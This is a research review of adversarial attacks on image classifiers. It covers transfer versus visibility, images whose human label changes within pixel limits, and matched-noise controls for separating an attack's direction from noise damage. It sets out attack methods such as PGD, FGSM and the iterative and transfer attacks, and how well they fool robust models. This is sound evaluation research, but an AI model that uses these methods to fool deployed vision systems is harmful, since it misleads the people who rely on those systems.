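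Dai and colleagues argue that the apparent conflict between transfer and invisibility is an artefact of fixing the pixel limit ε. A weak attack may look clean at 16/255 only because it rarely succeeds at that limit. They propose running each attack at a series of limits, recording its success rate and visibility scores at each one, and then comparing how much noise each attack needs to reach the same success rate.

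The test covered 1,000 images with limits from 2/255 to 32/255. At 16/255, PGD had the best PSNR of the seven existing attacks tested, 28.6 dB, but a success rate of only 32%. Stronger attacks reached the same success rate at much lower limits, where their images scored better than PGD's at 16/255.

PGD's 32% success rate is an average over eight models, one of which is the ResNet-50 used to compute the noise. If PGD fooled that network nearly every time, its average on the other seven was only about 22%. Including the ResNet-50 makes PGD look better at transfer than it is, but probably has little effect on the comparison, since it raises the other attacks' averages by a similar amount.

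The gap is clearest at a success rate of about 50%. Momentum FGSM needed a limit of 22/255 to reach that rate, while a stronger attack called MDCSMEF needed only 6/255. At 6/255, PSNR cannot fall below 32.6 dB, even if every colour value changes by the full limit. Momentum FGSM's PSNR had already dropped to 26.9 dB at 16/255. In this case the stronger attack needs less noise, whichever perceptual score one prefers.

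Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests at 8/255, so their own results allow a rough check. The success rates below are averages over four undefended models, none of which the attacks used to compute the noise.

| Attack and limit | Success rate | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 36% | 33.7 dB | 0.866 | 0.058 | 15 |
| CDA, 8/255 | 41% | 30.5 dB | 0.796 | 0.103 | 76 |
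| PGD, 16/255 | 54% | 28.1 dB | 0.714 | 0.175 | 34 |
| DI, 8/255 | 63% | 33.4 dB | 0.864 | 0.062 | 36 |
| DI, 16/255 | 76% | 28.0 dB | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66 |
| CDA, 16/255 | 95% | 24.2 dB | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,099 |

The results for DI support Dai and colleagues. At 8/255, DI succeeded more often than PGD did at 16/255, and its PSNR was more than five decibels higher. It also did much better on SSIM, LPIPS and colour difference, and only slightly worse on FID. Its advantage in success rate varied with the model under attack. On DenseNet-121, DI at the lower limit succeeded 91.6% of the time, compared with 79.6% for PGD at the higher limit, but on a vision transformer the two were about level at 21%.

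CDA is a counterexample. It was far more successful than DI at 16/255 but far less successful at 8/255. Linear interpolation between PGD's two results suggests that PGD would reach CDA's 41% success rate with a PSNR of about 32 dB, compared with 30.5 dB for CDA. An attack that is strong at a high limit can thus need more noise than PGD to reach a modest success rate. Comparing attacks at one success rate can therefore mislead, as can comparing them at one limit, and the whole curve of success rate against noise is a safer guide. Dai and colleagues tested no generative attacks, so their finding may not extend to them.

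The two groups' findings are compatible because they apply to different situations. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger attacks often leave more visible noise at the same pixel limit, which matters to anyone using a set of images attacked at 16/255. An attacker who is free to choose the limit can often use a stronger attack and leave less noise. The results at a fixed limit don't support the claim that better transfer itself requires more visible noise.

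Dai and colleagues use only computed scores, which they acknowledge are not equivalent to human perception. In Sen and colleagues' experiment with the panda, macaw and cat, pixel distances and SSIM failed to reflect how visible different patterns were, which is good reason for caution. This matters less for a gap as wide as 6/255 against 22/255 than for small differences in LPIPS. The students in Zhao and colleagues' study did not compare attacks at matched success rates, so their judgments cannot settle the matter. A direct test would set each attack's pixel limit so that all the attacks reach the same success rate, then ask people which images look altered.

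## When the attacked image no longer shows its label

People can usually name the object in an image with visible grain. But if the perturbation is strong enough, or has the right pattern, they start to see something else. The original label is then wrong, but the benchmark still uses it as the correct answer.

### Human labels within a pixel limit

The human label of an image is the class that people assign to it as it now looks. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, call it the oracle label and write it O(x). For a clean test photograph x, it is the label in the dataset. A pixel limit ε allows a whole set S(x) of altered versions of x, which they split in two:

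OI(x) = all images x' in S(x) with O(x') = O(x)

OS(x) = all images x' in S(x) with O(x') ≠ O(x).

OI stands for "oracle-invariant" and OS for "oracle-sensitive". The images in OS(x) are invalid because their original label no longer fits. Some show an object of another class, and others show nothing recognisable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) separates these cases by adding a "garbage class" for images that people cannot label.

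Raising the limit on how much an attack can change each pixel allows more invalid images, meaning images that no longer clearly show their label. On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues treat every image within 8/255 as valid. At 16/255 they find a mixture of valid and invalid images, including a frog that now looks partly like a deer, and at 32/255 they say many images change their label. They also link invalid images to the contrast of the original photograph, presumably because a faint object is easier to obscure.

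The usual score counts any answer that differs from the original label as an error, even when people would also give the attacked image a new label. Suppose people would relabel 100 out of 1,000 attacked images. A model that gave the same answers as people would have a robust accuracy of 90%, because the benchmark would mark 100 sensible answers as errors, while a model that repeated the original labels would score 100%.

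Invalid images can affect the score even if they are rare within the limit. An attack searches S(x) for an image to which the model gives a label other than the original label. If a model agreed with people everywhere, only invalid images would get a different label, and a strong enough attack would find one wherever one existed. The best possible score for such a model is therefore the share of test photographs with no invalid image within the limit.

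### Small changes that mislead people

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether two images can have similar pixel values and still look like different things. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to sort 25 small images into ten classes. Some participants saw clean images, some saw images altered by an ordinary attack, and others saw images with a perturbation of about the same size that the researchers had designed to mislead both people and the model. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

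| Images and size of change | Clean | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 size 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel limit 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A team member made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor. These digits also changed the model's answer, which by the usual rules is a successful attack, even if the model read the new digit just as the participants did. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used gradient attacks to make both the ordinary and the misleading images, but steered the ordinary ones towards a high SSIM with the original and the misleading ones towards a low SSIM.

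The CIFAR-10 changes were large by today's standards. A limit of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual 8/255, and an L2 size of 6 means a typical change of about 28/255. Sharif and colleagues took the 0.1 from the original FGSM paper, where it applied to rescaled data. The lowest scores also come from a deliberate search for misleading images. The ordinary attack better reflects what happens in a benchmark, and at a limit of 0.1 it lowered people's scores by 12 points.

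### Digits that change for people but not for the model

Invalid images can also make a model look better than it is. An invariance example is an image, changed within the allowed limit, that people give a new label while the model keeps the old one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can happen with a model that rounds every pixel of a digit to black or white before classifying it. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so changes smaller than half the pixel range rarely affect the rounded digit, and the model is very robust. But rounding also erases a dark grey stroke that a person can see on the black background. In one of the paper's examples, a one and a four become identical after rounding.

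Jacobsen, Tramèr and their co-authors also built an automatic attack. It takes a test digit and searches the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changes each pixel's value towards that of the matching pixel in that digit, as far as the limit permits. For the 2020 paper, one of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered.

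| Pixel limit | Method | Digits with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

These percentages depend on how many people must agree before a label counts as changed. The 2020 paper sets the threshold at 70%. The 2019 paper reports both 14% and 21% for the automatic attack at 0.3, and the higher figure may be based on just the most common answer. The threshold matters little for the unaltered digits, because everyone agreed on 98 out of 100.

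Tramèr and colleagues then tested the digits altered by up to 0.4 on a certified model, one with a mathematical proof of robustness. The proof guarantees that for 87% of the test digits, the model answers correctly and no change within 0.4 can alter its answer. On the 100 automatically generated examples, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

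Both agreement rates follow almost directly from the table. If people change their answer on 37% of the digits and the model hardly ever does, they will agree on about 63%. People changed their answer on 88% of the hand-made digits, which leaves agreement on about 12%. That is close to the 10% expected from guessing, but the model was probably repeating the original answers. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's answer stays the same over a range in which the right answer changes.

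Such a model can still do well on the ordinary test set because MNIST digits are clean, centred and upright, and few or none resemble the altered ones. It can therefore succeed with clues that would fail on handwriting in general. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST, even with noise of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes an 8.

Defences seem to make the problem worse. On the 37 automatic examples whose label changed for people at the 0.4 limit, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time. A model adversarially trained at 0.3 did so 16% of the time, and Binary-ABS, a defence that reduces images to black and white, did so 8% of the time, despite a reported robust accuracy of 60% at the 0.4 limit. These percentages correspond to 19, 6 and 3 digits, so the exact gaps are uncertain. In the 2019 version, even the undefended network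 matched people's labels on none of the changed digits at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from a series of models trained at limits from 0 to 0.4. The higher the training limit, the less often the models matched people's labels on the changed digits.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single limit can avoid this conflict. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different human label. If the limit is above ε*(x), a model that is robust over the whole range must be wrong about some image in it. If the limit is below ε*(x), the model may still fail on larger changes that don't alter the human label. They also prove that a distance measure without this conflict would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any picture correctly by finding the closest labelled example.

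Their experiments cover only digits, but they illustrate the same conflict with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Pasting a pineapple over the bird changes the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size, about 12/255 per colour value, would probably be visible, but the bird remains easy to recognise.

### Noise that hides the object

A model sometimes gives an image the same label as before even though people no longer recognise anything in it. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reversed the usual attack by setting a minimum size for the perturbation and lowering the model's loss on the true class instead of raising it. The model still gives the heavily altered image its original label with almost full confidence.

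Five people then labelled CIFAR-10 images altered either in this way or with random noise of the same L2 size. They could also answer "cannot tell".

| L2 size | Typical change | Human accuracy, attack | Human accuracy, random noise | "Cannot tell", attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 85% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 12/255 | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 23/255 | 63% | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 37/255 | 37% | 44% | 37% |
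| 16 | 74/255 | 8% | 5% | 83% |

The model's accuracy was 100% in every row, partly because the study kept only images on which the model's answer had not changed. But the attack almost always succeeded, even on an adversarially trained model with a robust accuracy of 45%. A benchmark that scored these images against their original labels would show perfect accuracy on pictures that people could not identify.

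Each figure for the attack is based on only 12 to 40 answers, too few to show whether its noise hides objects better or worse than random noise does. The study does show a large gap between people and the model at the highest noise levels, but those levels are far beyond the usual limits. At 8/255, the L2 size of a CIFAR-10 perturbation cannot exceed about 1.7, and people had no more trouble at 2.5 than with clean images.

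Borji also used a second network, VGG-11, as a substitute for human raters. At an L2 size of 16, it still gave the original label to 48.5% of the images, compared with 8% for people. A network may detect traces of the original class in an image that people can't recognize, which makes it a poor test of whether a label still fits.

### Why attacks on robust models draw another class

Attack noise from an ordinary network usually looks like meaningless speckle, but noise from an adversarially trained network often adds recognisable parts of another class, such as a snout or a wing.

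The gradient follows whatever features the model uses. An ordinary classifier can use any pattern that separates the classes in its training data, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Suppose a fine texture is on average two brightness steps stronger in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs. Over thousands of pixels, this difference adds up to a reliable clue. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can easily reverse it, and the reversal looks like noise.

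Adversarial training makes this clue useless, because the attack can reverse it in every training image. The model has to rely more on features that people also use and that eight brightness steps cannot easily reverse, such as the outline of an ear or a strongly marked coat. To raise the loss of such a model, an attack has to weaken the features of the original class or draw those of another. Addepalli and colleagues use this effect in their defence by attacking the model during training with a large perturbation limit, which deliberately produces label-changing images.

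In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested the effect on 119 people. They attacked four versions of the network ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at different L2 limits. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal categories. The main results are for 224-pixel photographs and perturbations with an L2 size of 30, which typically change each pixel value by about 20/255.

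Attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. After attacks on the network trained at an L2 limit of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Some of these may have been guesses about unclear pictures, since participants had to pick one of nine animals. But when the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal had almost no effect, even though it changed the image by the same L2 amount.

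Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the short viewing time does not explain the result. The effect also appears below an L2 size of 30. For the same network, more than 10% of answers named the target from a size of about 9 upwards. FGSM at 8/255 exceeds that size, reaching 12 on a photograph of the same resolution. The comparison with a pixel limit is loose, though, because an attack with only an L2 limit can concentrate its changes where they matter most. People were also less sensitive than the models, needing about twice the perturbation that a second network of the same robust type needed for the same disruption.

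The effect of attack noise on people also depends on the strength of adversarial training. Noise from the network trained at an L2 limit of 1 affected people less than noise from the one trained at 3. Training at 10 did not increase the effect further, and noise from that network disrupted people's answers less for the same amount of change. So more robustness does not always make a model's attack noise more meaningful to people.

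### What people pick up from attack noise

Some evidence suggests that people can also get some information from images that look meaningless. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed participants abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. Participants had to guess which of two labels the network had given each pattern, where the other label was taken at random from another image in the set. They picked the right one 74% of the time.

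Zhou and Firestone also used handwritten digits from the attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. People in the earlier study had mostly named such digits correctly. Zhou and Firestone instead asked which other digit the network had classified each one as, and 89% of participants chose the network's answer more often than chance would predict. The results are compatible, because people can recognize a 4 and also notice which strokes might make it look like a 7.

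Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed this kind of evidence and ran five experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly from image to image. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses, such as matching a colour to one of the few labels available. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

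Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether much fainter noise affects what people see. They altered a photograph in two ways, for example towards "cat" and towards "truck", when the original showed neither, and asked people which version looked more like a cat. At a limit of 2/255, people chose the version altered towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to compute the noise. The bias was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the limit. An experiment with briefly shown images and flipped copies of the noise had consistent results.

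In another comparison, both versions aimed at the same class but came from different types of network. People preferred the noise from a self-attention network, which compares distant parts of a picture, to the noise from a convolutional network, which builds up from small neighbourhoods. The preferred noise contained more edges, which may have helped people see a resemblance.

The images are still valid despite this. Veerabadran and colleagues report that people made few errors when they only had to name the object, even at 16/255. A forced choice can reveal a resemblance too faint to make anyone call an omelette a cat. Gaziv and colleagues also gave people a fixed set of answers, but that set included the original category, and most people no longer chose it.

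### Checking the failures of a record CIFAR-10 model

If attacks on robust models draw other classes into the image, the benchmark for the best defences should contain invalid images, which no longer show their label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255. They trained a network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic pictures from image generators. Its accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The AutoAttack result was a record at the time, up from 71.07% for the best earlier model.

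The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team labelled them all in their own time, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. Afterwards they labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. They call 39% of the invalid images "deceptive", because the network and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer. Some of these had gained features of birds, deer or dogs. The remaining invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object.

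The average person labelled the attacked images 25% less accurately than the clean versions, and every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of the network's 7,371 successes right. This gives

human accuracy = (7,371 + average number of failures that people got right) / 10,000 = 90.46%.

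An overall human accuracy of 90.46% means that the average person gave the original label to about 1,675 of the 2,629 failures, or 64%. GPT-4 did so for 1,160, or 44%, which would put its overall accuracy at 85.31%. Both totals count the other 7,371 images as correct. People would probably mislabel some of those, so 90.46% is an upper bound for these raters.

Bartoldson and colleagues also corrected the network's score by leaving out the invalid images:

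7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%.

The corrected score is almost six points higher, although the network's answers are the same. On the remaining images, estimated average human accuracy rises to 96.46%. By these figures the network is still well behind people, but the uncorrected score overstates how far it is from perfect performance.

### How far the correction holds

The main difficulty is that people also made mistakes on the clean versions. The paper's "25% lower" could mean percentage points or a proportion. If the average person got 64% of the attacked images right, they got about 89% of the clean versions right under the first reading and 85% under the second. Such errors are common with pictures only 32 pixels wide. Borji's five raters got 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, and participants in a study by Sharif and colleagues got 91% to 93%.

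The failures probably also include unusually difficult images. The network mislabels 632 of the 10,000 clean test images. These most likely stayed wrong under attack, and if so, they make up about a quarter of the 2,629 failures.

Only part of the human error comes from the attack. People got about 36% of the attacked versions wrong and 11% to 15% of the clean ones. The difference, spread over all 10,000 test images, is about six points. The other three or four points of the gap between 90.46% and 100% would probably exist without the attack. If the same proportions hold for the 727 invalid images, the attack caused roughly 425 to 500 of them. Leaving out only these would raise the network's score to about 77%, not 79.49%.

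The correction also covers only the network's failures. Some of the 7,371 successes may be invariance examples, where people see a new class but the network still outputs the original label. Removing 300 such images as well, for example, would give 7,071 / 8,973, or 78.8%. Nobody labelled the successes in this study, so the true number is unknown.

Other choices would raise the score slightly. The network gave the same answer as most people on the roughly 284 deceptive images, so one could count these as correct instead of leaving them out. With only the ambiguous images removed, the score would be 7,655 / 9,557, or 80.1%. The validity rule also tends to keep images in, because GPT-4's vote can make an image valid but never invalid, and four raters guessing at random would pass about 5% of unrecognisable images.

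The effect of the choice of raters is harder to judge. All three were on the research team and knew the study's purpose, which could have influenced what they accepted as recognisable. They also knew the ten classes and had no time limit, so they may have done better than most people would. A larger group with no stake in the result could settle this, especially if different people saw the clean and attacked versions.

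Together, these checks suggest a corrected score between about 77% and 80%. That range is as wide as the 2.6-point improvement that gave the network its record.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to their training results to predict how robust accuracy grows with computing power. The curves level off near 90%, close to the human estimate. They take this as a sign that invalid images set a limit that no amount of training can overcome. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human estimate includes errors on clean pictures and the curves extend far beyond any model they trained. The human raters also saw only images made to fool this network. Attacking a more robust network would produce different images, perhaps with more or fewer invalid ones.

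Even so, the study contradicts Addepalli and colleagues' statement that CIFAR-10 attacks within 8/255 are imperceptible and therefore leave the human label unchanged. They illustrate the statement with example pictures, and it may well hold for most images, since Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images for only about 7% of the test set, even by the uncorrected count. The models also differ. The existing defences that Addepalli and colleagues trained at 8/255 have a robust accuracy of only about 49%, and attacks on weaker models may produce less convincing features of other classes. A limit of 8/255 thus leaves most labels correct but does not guarantee that any particular attacked image still matches its label.

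## Separating the attack's effect from that of ordinary noise

A fall in accuracy under attack can include ordinary noise damage, even when every image keeps its label. To find out how much, researchers can test the model a third time, on images with a matched-noise control. This is a perturbation of the same size as the attack but without its computed direction. If A is the accuracy on one fixed set of images, then

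total drop = A(clean) − A(attack)

noise part = A(clean) − A(control)

direction part = A(control) − A(attack).

The noise part is the drop in accuracy caused by ordinary noise, and the direction part is the rest of the total drop. Mistakes the model already makes on clean images largely cancel out in the subtraction.

### Two invented cases

The accuracies in this table are invented. Both rows describe the same model, first at a moderate pixel limit and then at a much larger one.

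| Limit | Clean | Control | Attack | Total drop | Noise part | Direction part | Direction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate ε | 95% | 88% | 30% | 65 points | 7 points | 58 points | 89% |
| Large ε | 95% | 40% | 5% | 90 points | 55 points | 35 points | 39% |

At the moderate limit, nearly all of the drop in accuracy comes from the attack's direction. At the larger limit the attack looks more powerful, but noise of that strength alone lowers accuracy by 55 points, and the direction's share of the drop shrinks to 39%. If the noise grew until it wiped out the picture, the control alone would bring a ten-class model down to about 10% accuracy, the rate for guessing, and the direction could account for no more than those last ten points. People wouldn't recognise the pictures either, so the images would be invalid.

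The smaller direction part at the larger limit doesn't show that the direction matters less there. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the direction part cannot exceed the accuracy left under the control, which is 40 points in the second row. If the direction part were still 58 points, the two parts would add up to 113 points, more than the model's original accuracy. Many images would be misclassified because of either the noise or the direction alone, and the subtraction counts all of them as noise damage.

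The trend reverses among images the model still gets right under the control. The attack breaks 58 of every 88 of these images (66%) at the moderate limit and 35 of every 40 (88%) at the larger one. These figures assume that any image the model gets right under attack is also one it gets right under the control, which researchers can check by recording the results for each image. This percentage is the better guide to how dangerous the attack is, but the direction's share better shows how much of a published drop is noise damage. Readers can calculate both if a study reports all three accuracies.

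### Why random noise does little harm at small limits

Under the linear approximation that Goodfellow and colleagues used to derive FGSM, the attack raises the loss by ε·Σ|gᵢ|, where the gᵢ are the gradient entries. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, the average rise is zero, and a typical rise or fall is only ε·√(Σgᵢ²). FGSM's advantage over random signs of the same size is therefore

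Σ|gᵢ| / √(Σgᵢ²).

This ratio is largest when all gradient entries have the same magnitude. It then equals √d, where d is the number of colour values in the image, which gives 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a 224-pixel photograph. Real gradients are uneven, which lowers the ratio, but random noise usually still has to be many times stronger than FGSM noise to change the loss as much. For an attack with an L2 limit, the advantage over random noise of the same L2 size is √d even when the gradient is uneven.

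The approximation breaks down for strong noise because a gradient computed on the clean image cannot account for the details that the noise erases. The direction part should therefore account for most of the effect at small limits, and the noise part should reach a similar size at large ones.

### What each control keeps from the attack

A control has to match the attack in everything except the computed direction, and no control manages this completely.

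| Control | Same as in the attack | Different from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs of ±ε | Size | Texture, tints, position on the picture |
| Shuffled pixels | Size, histogram of changes, tint of each pixel | Texture, position on the picture |
| The attack's noise, flipped | Size, histogram, texture in mirror image | Position on the picture |
| Noise made for another image | Approximate size, kind of texture | Fit with this particular picture |

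Random signs are a suitable control for FGSM, which also moves nearly every value by the full limit. They are too strong for PGD. In the measurements by Zhao and colleagues, PGD's typical change was only about 10/255 under a limit of 16/255, so the squared change from random signs of ±16/255 would be more than two and a half times as large. The control would then exaggerate how much of the attack's effect comes from noise and make the attack's direction look less important than it is. Random changes of ±10/255 would be a fairer match.

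Shuffling avoids this problem because it reuses the attack's changes and only moves them to random places. But it destroys any texture in the noise, and texture affects how much damage noise does. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compares several kinds of noise with the same energy on small classifiers for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures. One kind changed each pixel independently, and others shifted whole rows or whole columns. Another stayed within the image's own subspace, roughly the row and column patterns already in the picture, and usually lowered accuracy more slowly than the rest. So if the attack's noise has a pattern, comparing it with noise matched only in size can give a wrong estimate of how much of the attack's effect is due to ordinary noise.

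The same experiments show why researchers need a control at every limit they report. Networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the values inside a network, often stayed accurate under weak noise but lost accuracy sharply once the noise passed a moderate strength. Similar networks without the layer tended to lose accuracy more gradually. Even if noise causes little of the accuracy loss at 4/255, it may therefore cause much more at 16/255.

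Flipping the perturbation keeps its texture but moves it to other parts of the image. Clipping can complicate the comparison, because a flipped change may land on a nearly white pixel, where clipping shrinks it.

Attack noise made for another image is the least reliable control, since it may still contain a direction that works as an attack. *A Knowledge-guided Adversarial Defense for Resisting Malicious Visual Manipulation* (2025) describes noise that protects photographs from face-editing models. The researchers added the noise made for one photograph to 249 others because they hoped it would still work. When transferred noise does as much harm as the original attack, the cause could be ordinary damage or a direction that works on many images. Adding random noise of the same size would help to tell which.

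Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying random noise of the same size as the attack, but as a check that the attack works. They suggest trying 10,000 or more random perturbations per image and checking that these succeed less often than the white-box attack. If random search finds mistakes that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack isn't working properly. The success rate of such a search can't serve as the noise part. If a single random perturbation has a one in a thousand chance of fooling the model on some image, at least one of 10,000 tries will almost certainly succeed, even though noise hardly ever harms that image. For the noise part, researchers should average over the random tries instead of keeping the worst one.

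### Random noise on handwritten digits

The first paper on adversarial examples, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), already included a matched control. The researchers trained three small networks on MNIST. Networks A and B learned from one half of the training images, and network C, which had the same layout as A, learned from the other half. The attack, which predates FGSM, searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Typical changes were about 0.06 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 15 brightness steps. As the control, the researchers added Gaussian noise of the same typical size to the same test digits.

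| Error rate | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Attack computed on the same network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack computed on A | – | 26.2% | 5.9% |

The error rate under attack was 100% by design, because the search continued until each network failed. Ordinary noise of the same size raised the error rate by at most half a point, so the comparison is still informative. Of the 98-point drop in network A's accuracy, 0.2 points can be attributed to noise of that size and the other 97.8 to the direction of the perturbation.

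Even much stronger noise did less harm than the attack. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, about 16 times the size of the attack, accuracy was still 51% on digits that people could hardly read. This fits reasonably well with the linear model's estimate of a 28-fold advantage for the attack on images of this size.

The control is more useful for transfer attacks, whose effects are often small enough to confuse with damage from noise. Perturbations computed on A raised C's error rate 3.8 points from its clean level, to 5.9%, and noise explains 0.3 of those points. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same perturbations to a size of 0.1, C's error rate rose to 43%, while Gaussian noise of that size produced only 2.7%. The larger perturbations thus transferred better almost entirely because they went further in a harmful direction. FGSM transfers better than the basic iterative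 method in some tests and leaves more noise in the image, but on these digits at least, extra noise without the right direction would hardly have helped.

Clean accuracy matters just as much in such comparisons. In another of their tests, a linear classifier with heavily restricted weights mislabelled 21.1% of digits that carried another network's perturbations. It also mislabelled 21.2% of the clean training digits, so the first figure is not evidence that the transfer attack succeeded.

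### The collapse of accuracy at large limits

Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM on Inception v3 without a noise control. Accuracy fell at a perturbation size of 2/255 and again above 32/255, probably for different reasons. Random noise of 2/255 would barely affect such a network, so the first fall must come almost entirely from the direction of the perturbation. The second is probably noise damage, since the pictures become unrecognisable.

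The flat stretch in between is harder to explain. From 2/255 to 32/255, the limit grows sixteenfold and the squared change 256-fold, yet accuracy hardly changes. Ordinary noise may do little damage over this range. Alternatively, the damage from noise may grow while the damage from the attack's direction shrinks, because FGSM's single gradient is a poor guide over long steps. Testing random signs at each limit would have shown which explanation is right.

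A flat curve is also a warning sign by the standards of Carlini and colleagues, who advise researchers to verify that a larger limit always makes the attack more successful and to raise the limit until accuracy falls to the level of random guessing. Both checks can expose a broken attack. But at limits where random noise would also reduce the model to guessing, the result is no longer evidence about the model's weakness to attacks.

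### When added noise undoes an attack

Kurakin and colleagues found that adding ordinary noise to an attacked image can raise accuracy. If noise and direction acted independently, it would lower accuracy about as much as it does for a clean image. They printed clean and attacked images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the cropped photographs. This process adds some blur, noise and colour change. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy before and after the process, at an attack limit of 16/255. The "least likely class" method is an iterative attack that aims for the class with the lowest predicted probability.

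| Attack at 16/255 | Clean, digital | Clean, photographed | Attacked, digital | Attacked, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.3% | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 81.4% | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least likely class | 79.4% | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

Each row comes from a random sample of 102 images, so differences of a few points mean little. But the contrast in the last row is too large to be due to sampling. The camera lowered the model's accuracy by about eight points on clean images and raised it by 59 on attacked ones.

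Kurakin and colleagues measured this effect for each kind of image damage using a destruction rate. This is the share of images, among those the model got right when clean and wrong when attacked, that it got right again after the damage was added. In tests on 1,000 images, Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression had destruction rates of up to 80% to 90% for the iterative attacks. Changing the brightness or contrast had rates below 5% for FGSM and the basic iterative method.

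Their explanation is that iterative attacks depend on subtle combinations of pixel values, which a small disturbance breaks up, while FGSM's coarser perturbation survives better. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports the same interaction in CLIP, a widely used family of models trained to match pictures with text. As the researchers added stronger random noise, accuracy on attacked images rose substantially while accuracy on clean images declined only gradually.

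The noise part therefore describes only the effect of noise on clean images, and noise can have a different effect on attacked ones. Finding out how an attack performs under camera noise requires testing the two together, because adding their separate drops could give an answer that is wrong by tens of points.

### The same noise upside down

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used a stricter control than random noise and tested people as well as networks. Their photographs came from three pairs of classes, which were cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph they computed noise that pushed ten networks towards the other class, changing each pixel by at most 32/255, and they kept only the attacked images that fooled all ten. The control was the same noise flipped vertically.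 To prevent clipping, they first compressed the brightness of every photograph into the range from 40 to 215.

Two further networks had no part in computing the noise.

| Network and classes | Accuracy with attack noise | Accuracy with flipped noise | Direction part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 8.7% | 93% | 84 points |
| ResNet-50, spiders and snakes | 9.4% | 91% | 82 points |
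| ResNet-50, broccoli and cabbage | 13% | 85% | 72 points |
| Inception v3, cats and dogs | 6.0% | 95% | 89 points |
| Inception v3, spiders and snakes | 6.9% | 92% | 85 points |
| Inception v3, broccoli and cabbage | 17% | 94% | 77 points |

The paper does not list clean accuracy for these photographs, but it cannot exceed 100%, so the noise part is at most 15 points, and less than 10 in most rows. That is surprisingly little for a limit of 32/255, at which people can easily see the noise. It also suggests that ordinary noise contributed little along the flat stretch of Kurakin and colleagues' FGSM curve, which ends at the same limit. The comparison is rough because noise probably lowers accuracy less on broad classes such as "dog" than on ImageNet's thousand narrow ones, and because an iterative attack leaves less noise than FGSM. Keeping only the most successful attacks probably also enlarged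 the direction part.

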